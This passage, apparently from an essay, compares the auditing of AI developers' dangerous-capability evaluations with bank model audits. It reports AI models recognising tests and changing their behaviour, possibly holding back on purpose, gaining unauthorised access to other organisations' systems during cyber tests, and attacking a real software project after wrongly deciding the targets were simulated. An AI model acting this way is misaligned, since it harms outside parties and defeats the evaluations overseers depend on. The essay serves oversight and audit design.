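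The auditor also needs to know whether evaluators can object and be heard. The auditor can start with their reporting line and pay, since a bonus for an on-time release would be a bad sign. Gomez and colleagues propose two checks that reveal more. The auditor looks for releases that the safety policy stopped or changed, and for releases that went ahead despite a recorded safety concern. Releases that went ahead aren't necessarily wrong, because executives may have good reasons to overrule an evaluator. But those reasons should be on file, and the auditor should ask the evaluator in private whether the file is accurate.

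The next check compares what the company published with the raw records. Under the IIA's checklist, bank auditors trace a set of data back to its source. At an AI developer, the auditor should work in both directions, tracing claims in the public report back to the logs to find any without support, and tracing randomly chosen logs forward to the report to find omitted results. The auditor also compares the wording at each stage, because "we found no evidence of this ability in a two-day test" can easily become "the AI model lacks this ability" in the public report.

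Finally, the auditor follows up on exceptions, as a bank's auditor does. A developer may release an AI model before one evaluation is complete, or accept a weak test on condition that someone improves it. In such cases, the auditor tests whether the temporary safeguards operated.

### Thirty-six successes in 200 attempts

Suppose a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards once an AI model succeeds in 20% of its attempts at a set of hacking tasks. The evaluators report 36 successes in 200 attempts, or 18%, so the developer plans to release the AI model with its ordinary safeguards. The auditor decides to check the scoring.

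The auditor takes the records of all 36 successes, adds a random 50 of the 164 recorded failures, shuffles them and removes the original scores. A specialist who had no part in the evaluation then scores all 86. The sample must include successes because either kind of record could have been scored wrongly, and rescoring only failures could only raise the success rate. The shuffling stops the specialist from guessing which answer the auditor expects.

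The specialist agrees with all 36 successes but finds that three of the 50 failures should have been scored as successes. In each case the AI model had broken in and copied the right password, but the scoring program rejected it because of an extra space.

Three errors in 50 is a rate of 6%. If the same rate holds for all 164 recorded failures, about 0.06 × 164 = 9.8 of them were really successes, and the corrected score is

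(36 + 9.8) / 200 = 22.9%.

A sample of 50 gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. With three errors in 50, a standard 95% confidence interval is 1.3% to 16.5%, or 2 to 27 errors among the 164 failures.

| | Successes in 200 attempts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' report | 36 | 18% |
| Confirmed so far | 39 | 19.5% |
| Threshold | 40 | 20% |
| Estimate from the sample | about 46 | about 23% |
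| 95% range | about 38 to 63 | about 19% to 32% |

The bottom of the range is a little too low, since the specialist has already confirmed 39 successes. Finding one more success among the 114 failures that nobody has reread would bring the score to the threshold. If errors are anywhere near as common among those 114 as in the sample, the full count will almost certainly reach the threshold.

The auditor should report that the score is unreliable and that the evaluators must rescore every record, but should not report that the AI model crossed the threshold. The estimate of 23% rests on three records, and the evaluators may dispute them. Rescoring the remaining 114 would replace the estimate with an actual count, and at 20 minutes a record it would take one person about a week. The safety policy also gives the decision about thresholds to particular people, and if the auditor makes it for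 them, nobody independent will be left to check it.

The auditor should still tell the board at once that the 18% is wrong and that one more error would change the outcome. The directors can then ask the executives to delay the release for a week or add the stronger safeguards in the meantime. The evaluators should also find out which other tests used the same scoring program, because an extra space could have lowered those scores too.

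Even if the specialist had found no errors in a random sample of the failures, the correct score could still have reached the threshold. Correcting four wrong scores among the 164 failures would have been enough, and a random sample of 50 would miss all four about 23% of the time. To cut that risk to 5%, the specialist would have to rescore about half of the failures. The closer a score is to the threshold, the more records the auditor needs to read, and for a score this close it is simpler to read them all.

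The auditor could have raised another problem without reading any records. Even with perfect scoring, 36 successes in 200 independent attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 13% to 24%. If the policy is about the AI model's ability and not about one batch of attempts, a score of 18% never showed that the AI model was below 20%.

### When to run the test again

Rescoring can correct the count of what the AI model did, but it can't show what the AI model would have done with better tools or more time. If the evaluators gave the AI model poor instructions, all 200 records could be accurate and the score could still be far too low. The auditor can find some of these problems in the elicitation record. If the record shows that the evaluators never provided the debugger required by company policy, the auditor can send the test back without running anything.

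A limited rerun makes sense when the records leave auditors in doubt about a result and resolving that doubt could change a decision. Rerunning a test has little value if the score is already over the threshold, because the stronger safeguards apply anyway. A rerun is much more worthwhile when the score is just below the threshold, or when the developer is about to take an irreversible step, such as publishing the weights.

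Suppose the logs show that 60 of the failed attempts ended at the one-hour limit while the AI model was still working, and the evaluators say that more time wouldn't have helped. The auditor picks 40 of the 60 at random and has 20 repeated with the one-hour limit and 20 with a four-hour limit. The one-hour repeats are needed because an AI model's behaviour varies between attempts, so some failures will turn into successes on a second try whatever the limit. If one of the one-hour repeats succeeds and eight of the four-hour repeats do, the extra time probably made the difference, since chance alone would favour the four-hour repeats by that much only about 1% of the time.

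The auditor still shouldn't calculate a new score from these 40 attempts, because they all come from tasks that the AI model had failed. The auditor should report that the result depends on the time limit and that the evaluators should repeat the whole test with a longer one. Ideally, the evaluators or an outside team operate the AI model while the auditor chooses the attempts and watches. This keeps the rerun within the rule against duplication, because the auditor is testing one of the evaluators' claims and leaving the measurement to them.

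The auditor should report a reassuring rerun carefully. Even if none of the 20 longer attempts succeeds, the true success rate on such attempts could be as high as 14%. The rerun also wouldn't show whether better prompts or extra training would change the result, because the auditor didn't vary them.

Repeating a test also would not detect an AI model that recognises the test and holds back, because the model could hold back both times. The Singapore Consensus lists efficient ways of detecting rare or suppressed capabilities as a subject for further research. Until evaluators have a reliable method, the auditor can check whether they looked for signs of holding back, and should state in the report to the board that the score reflects the model's ability only if the model was trying.

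## Where the comparison with banks fails

A bank that estimates a 2% chance of default learns within a year or so whether the estimate was about right, but an AI developer that judges its model unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon may never find out whether it was right, or may find out only from a disaster. Other differences matter too, but this one weakens the comparison most.

### Almost no outcomes to count

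Without back-testing, an auditor mostly has to judge arguments, and a clean record is a weak argument when the event in question is rare.

Pluto and Tasche (2005), in *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, worked out how weak it is for loans. Their example is a bank with 800 borrowers, none of whom defaulted last year. As with clean files in an audit sample, the chance that n independent borrowers all avoid default is (1 − p)^n, where p is each one's chance of defaulting. The largest p for which that chance is still at least 10% is

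p = 1 − 0.1^(1/n).

For 800 borrowers, a year without defaults rules out only default rates above 0.29% at 90% confidence. For the 300 borrowers with the weakest ratings, the limit is 0.76%, or 1.89% if the defaults are correlated.

For catastrophes, the same formula gives a limit too high to be reassuring. If a developer has gone three years without causing one (n = 3), and the yearly chance has stayed the same, the limit on that chance is 54%. Lowering it to 1% would take about 229 years without a catastrophe. Counting conversations instead of years doesn't help. After a billion harmless conversations, the limit is about 2.3 in a billion for each one, but at that rate the next billion would bring 2.3 catastrophes on average. The yearly chance also changes, because developers keep releasing more capable AI models.

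Banks have a milder version of this problem, since some borrowers, such as governments and other banks, hardly ever default. The Basel Committee of international bank supervisors first addressed it in *Validation of low-default portfolios in the Basel II Framework* (2005). In its current text, *Credit risk* (2026), the Committee accepts that back-testing may prove little for such loans and suggests that a bank pool its records with those of other banks, or compare its ratings with bond prices and the views of rating agencies. If an estimate is too unreliable, the bank can use the upper end of the estimate's range instead.

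A bank can also count how often borrowers fall to a worse rating. Suppose 2% of top-rated borrowers fall to the middle grade in a year, 3% of middle-rated borrowers fall to the bottom grade, and 10% of bottom-rated borrowers default. The chance that a top-rated borrower takes those three steps in three years is 0.02 × 0.03 × 0.10, or 0.006%. The bank can estimate this even if it has never seen a top-rated borrower default.

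An AI developer could borrow some of these methods. If its policy applied the 20% threshold to the upper end of the range, 36 successes in 200 attempts would count as 24% instead of 18%, so the AI model would need the stronger safeguards. Developers could also pool their records of near misses, which are their closest equivalent to a falling credit rating.

Near misses help only if somebody finds them. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of cyberattack ability. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models online. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of the models' actions. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of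 transcripts, and staff found a fourth incident in them in August while assembling records for METR. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

Predictions are another substitute, and they produce results within months. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, which includes an item on whether the developer has predicted near-term performance. Suppose evaluators predict 20 scores for the next AI model and give each a range that should contain the true score 80% of the time. About 16 scores should fall inside their ranges. If the ranges were accurate and the scores independent, only nine would fall inside by chance less than once in 1,000 times. Scores for one AI model tend to move together, so the real odds are less extreme, but the auditor would still have good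 reason to doubt that the evaluators understand how fast abilities are growing.

Another check used for banks would transfer to AI evaluations. The Basel Committee has more trust in risk estimates that a bank also uses to run its business, because a bank has an incentive to minimise estimates that only determine how much capital it must hold. An AI developer benefits from high scores on the coding tests it shows to customers, but from low scores on tests of cyberattack ability. If a new AI model writes far better code than the last one but seems hardly better at exploiting flaws in code, the auditor should ask why.

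Whichever of these methods evaluators use, nobody can estimate how often a near miss would turn into a catastrophe. Banks can estimate the equivalent step, from the bottom rating to default, because bottom-rated borrowers default often enough. Accurate predictions show that evaluators understand their tests, but the tests may still be poor measures of danger.

Bank supervisors eventually stopped relying on banks' measurements for some risks. The Basel Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) states that exposures with few defaults "cannot be modelled reliably or robustly". The committee withdrew the advanced modelling option for loans to large companies and financial institutions. It also stopped banks from using their own models to set capital for operational risk, which covers losses from failed processes, people and systems or from outside events. AI misuse is more like operational risk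 than like a loan default. For the models that remained, the committee set a floor. If the standard formula puts a bank's risk-weighted assets at €100 billion, the bank must use at least €72.5 billion, even if its own models produce a lower figure. The equivalent for an AI developer would be a minimum set of safeguards required regardless of test scores.

### When the AI model suspects a test

Rating a loan can't make it perform better, but testing an AI model might change how it behaves. The UK AI Security Institute found in December 2026 that in 96% of the episodes of one test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). If a model behaves well only because it suspects a test, the result is a poor guide to what it will do for customers.

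A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own measure, suspicion affected a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts in an automated audit of Mythos 5.2's behaviour. The figure for Claude Opus 5 was 32%. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed, or even of whether it became better or worse. A reader who knows only the 43% can't tell how much to discount a good result.

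Banks do deal with people who know they are being judged. A company that wants a loan may delay paying its suppliers to have more cash when the bank checks. Manufacturers have cheated on tests too, and McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulation of diesel emissions tests. A bank has the advantage that the borrower eventually has to pay.

Bad results, at least, keep most of their value as evidence when an AI model believes it is being tested. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied the incident in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. It found that the AI model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It therefore recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the AI model appears to believe that nothing is real. An AI model that wrongly decides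 a person is imaginary can make the same mistake outside a test. An auditor can apply this advice by looking for bad results that evaluators dismissed because the AI model "knew it was a test".

The objection applies in full to good results. Suppose an AI model behaves well in all 1,000 test episodes but suspects in 960 of them that it is being tested. With only 40 episodes free of that suspicion, the true rate of bad behaviour in such episodes could still be as high as 7%, at 95% confidence. Those 40 may also be unusual, for example because they were short or easy. An auditor can report this weakness to the board, but even a more thorough audit can't fix it.

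### Auditing without a settled standard

An auditor needs a standard to audit against, and AI evaluators have no agreed rule for how many tasks a test of cyberattack ability should contain, how much elicitation is enough, or how many scoring errors are too many. The US guidance on bank models doesn't provide these rules because it excludes generative AI. Without them, an evaluator can dismiss an auditor's finding as a difference of opinion. Auditors at European banks were in the same position before 2017 because they had no detailed guidance on how to discount money recovered after a default.

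McCaslin and colleagues found no widely used standard even for documenting tests of dangerous abilities. Developers often omit basic details of method from their reports, and some claim that an AI model beats the average human without making clear how expert the humans were. OpenAI once converted a published biology test from multiple choice to open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. That may well have improved the test, but outsiders can't interpret the new scores unless OpenAI documents the change well.

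McCaslin and colleagues drew up the STREAM standard after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies, and it would give auditors a lot to check. Under STREAM, a report should state which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and which version of the AI model was tested. If people graded the answers, it should state how often they agreed. If a program did, it should state whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or other programs. It should also describe notable disagreements about what the results mean. When a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer gives it to an independent body and publishes that body's statement instead.

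An auditor could start checking for these items now, because each one is either in the report or missing from it. McCaslin and colleagues also point to medicine, where reporting standards for clinical trials helped with similar problems. If developers all describe their tests in the same way, researchers can compare the tests and identify the poor ones.

But STREAM covers the quality of reporting and explicitly leaves out the quality of the tests. A developer could satisfy every item with a full and honest description of a bad test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) proposes a scale of "AI Assurance Levels" for audits by outsiders, which readers can use to judge how much confidence an audit supports. Experts still have to agree on what a good test of cyberattack ability looks like. Until they do, auditors can reach firm conclusions about a developer's records but only tentative ones about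 whether its tests are adequate.

### A new release before the audit is finished

A bank may use a default formula for years, so a yearly auditor will probably see it more than once. At an AI developer, the auditor could spend the autumn examining tests of an AI model that the company has already replaced. The figure of 110 days between major releases dates from 2024, and some gaps are now shorter. Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.1 by September 9, 2026, and Mythos 5.2 followed two months later.

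The threats also change quickly. Gomez and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports on criminal use of its AI models. In August 2025 the company described attacks that people still closely directed. By November it described a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80–90% of the work. An audit plan written that summer would have been out of date by the end of the year.

Much of what an auditor examines changes more slowly than the models, though. The rules on who may overrule an evaluator don't change with every release, and Gomez and colleagues think a yearly audit suits them. For what changes faster, they suggest repeating an audit after a safety incident, an unexpected jump in ability or the crossing of a threshold. Developers could also automate some checks, such as confirming that the released weights match the tested ones, and run them at every release. Similarly, the OCC and the other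 US agencies now let the timing of validation depend partly on how often and how much a bank model changes.

Automation doesn't speed up judgement. Even the quick reviews that Gomez and colleagues describe take six to eight weeks, which is most of a two-month gap between releases. More frequent audits also take evaluators away from evaluating, and the same people answer the auditors' questions each time.

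Following up on a finding is even harder. The Federal Reserve wants bank auditors to watch a correction long enough to see whether it lasts. If evaluators correct a scoring program in March and abandon the test in May because new AI models score close to the maximum, the auditor never learns whether the correction worked. The auditor can at least tell the board how long people had to interpret the results before release, which is one of the items in STREAM. Directors would understand "three days" without technical training.

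### No examiner behind the auditor

When a bank's auditor criticises the formula for predicting loan defaults, managers know that a supervisor may read the report. Supervisors can restrict the use of a bank's model or make the bank hold more capital. They also review banks' estimates for loans with few defaults, and can act if a bank has not done enough to make up for the lack of data.

Government testers in Britain lack the power over AI developers that examiners have over banks, which can't skip an examination. Anthropic skipped the UK AI Security Institute's tests for the first time when it released Mythos 5.1, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). The EU's AI Act puts legal duties on developers, but its code of practice lets them choose who assesses their risk management.

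Internal audit can work without an examiner. Most listed companies have internal auditors but no resident supervisor, and the auditors get their authority from the board. Scrutiny from outsiders without legal powers can also help. Anthropic's staff noticed the transcripts were missing because they were preparing to show records to METR, just as a bank's staff find gaps in their files when preparing for an examination. Legal powers don't guarantee a good result either, as SVB's failure showed.

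The difference matters most when the board sides with the executives. If a bank's board does not act on an auditor's report of a dangerous weakness, the auditor can still expect examiners to find the report. An auditor at an AI developer may have no one else to persuade. Outside reviewers could fill part of the examiners' role if they had a right to read internal audit reports, but a developer that grants this right voluntarily can also withdraw it.

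### Five evaluations instead of 300 bank models

A bank auditor has hundreds of models to sample from, but an AI developer might have only five evaluations that determine which safeguards an AI model needs. If one of the five is faulty and the auditor picks two at random, the chance of missing the faulty one is 60%. The auditor should examine all five, and in more depth than a bank auditor would examine most files.

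Five evaluations are a manageable number to audit, but so few give the auditor little evidence about how validators behave. Suppose a good team of validators would object to one bank model or AI release in ten. It would approve 60 bank models in a row only 0.2% of the time, so such a record would be very suspicious. It would approve six AI releases in a row 53% of the time. The auditor of an AI developer may therefore need years to learn from the record whether anyone dares to object, and will have to rely more on interviews.

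Audit is also harder to distinguish from validation when there are only a few evaluations. An auditor who repeats two of a bank's 60 back-tests is plainly sampling, but one who repeats two of five AI evaluations is redoing 40% of the work. To keep audit separate from validation, the auditor can repeat parts of each evaluation, such as the scoring of some attempts, and leave the rest to the validators.

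Auditors still need to sample, because each evaluation can produce an enormous number of records, but sampling works badly for rare events. If an auditor had drawn 1,000 transcripts at random from the 141,000 that Anthropic first searched, the chance of including any of the three incidents would have been about 2%. Only a program can search that many records, so the auditor has to test the search. One way is to plant 50 known incidents among the transcripts and count how many the search finds.

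That test would not have caught Anthropic's mistake of leaving out an entire set of transcripts. To catch it, the auditor needs a separate list of which tests had internet access, perhaps from network records, to compare with the list of transcripts searched. Bank auditors face the same problem in finding a model that nobody put in the inventory.

### Who is left to do the work

The people best able to judge an evaluation have usually designed evaluations, often at the company in question. If AI companies adopted the Federal Reserve's one-year waiting period for bank auditors, an evaluation team could replace most of its tests before a former member was allowed to audit it.

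Outside specialists have conflicts of interest too. Gomez and colleagues warn about audit firms that also sell advice or software to the companies they audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* has an appendix on the risks of having the audited company pay for the audit, and on the alternatives. The field is also small. Two of the eight people who wrote STREAM worked at METR, which reviews developers' evaluations, and AI companies were among those consulted. This is not improper, and a standard written without practitioners would probably be worse, but an auditor who wants a second opinion may find that the second expert helped write the standard or works with the first.

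A developer that combines its own auditors with hired specialists, as Gomez and colleagues propose, can change the mix as it learns. Monzo, a British bank, outsourced all of its internal audit in 2018, later shared the work with an outside firm, and by 2024 did most of it with its own staff.

Much of the work also needs patience more than expertise. An auditor without technical training could have found most of the failures at JPMorgan and SVB, and could compare a list of test runs with a published report. The shortage of specialists is most serious when judging whether a test measures the right thing. A developer with one good specialist should assign that person to this question and have someone else check the version records.

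### A clean audit of an untested measurement

Most of these objections imply that an audit would achieve less at an AI developer than at a bank, but it might also do harm. Suppose executives tell the board that an AI model scored 18% against a threshold of 20%. Without an audit, a cautious director might ask who had checked the score. The director may not ask if an audit report has just rated the evaluation process "satisfactory", even though the auditors only confirmed that the right people had signed the right forms. If the score is wrong, the developer may then release the model without anyone noticing the error.

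The substitutes for back-testing make this more likely. Where a bank has few defaults, the Basel Committee accepts that checks on process can help satisfy a supervisor that the estimates are reasonable, alongside other evidence such as comparisons with outside ratings. An AI developer may have little other evidence, in which case a supervisor would have to rely mainly on the check on process. McCaslin and colleagues note that developers' reports already look like scientific papers but often fall short of scientific standards of evidence. A favourable audit opinion would make these reports look even more reliable.

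The best defence of process audits is that an honest one can reduce trust in an evaluation that nobody independent has tested. If the auditor opens the report with "no one outside the evaluation team has checked this score", a director who reads it will trust the score less than before. Abandoning process audits would also let through real faults that a test of the AI model's abilities would not reveal, including unreported runs and last-minute changes to the model.

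This reply depends on people reading the report. Busy directors may not read it, and customers and politicians will see only a line in a press release saying that independent auditors reviewed the company's safety tests. An auditor can make it less likely that they are misled by refusing to give an overall rating until someone has validated the evaluations, and by requiring the company to quote the scope of the audit whenever it quotes the result. Executives will like these rules least when they have a release to announce, so the board should adopt them before the first audit begins.
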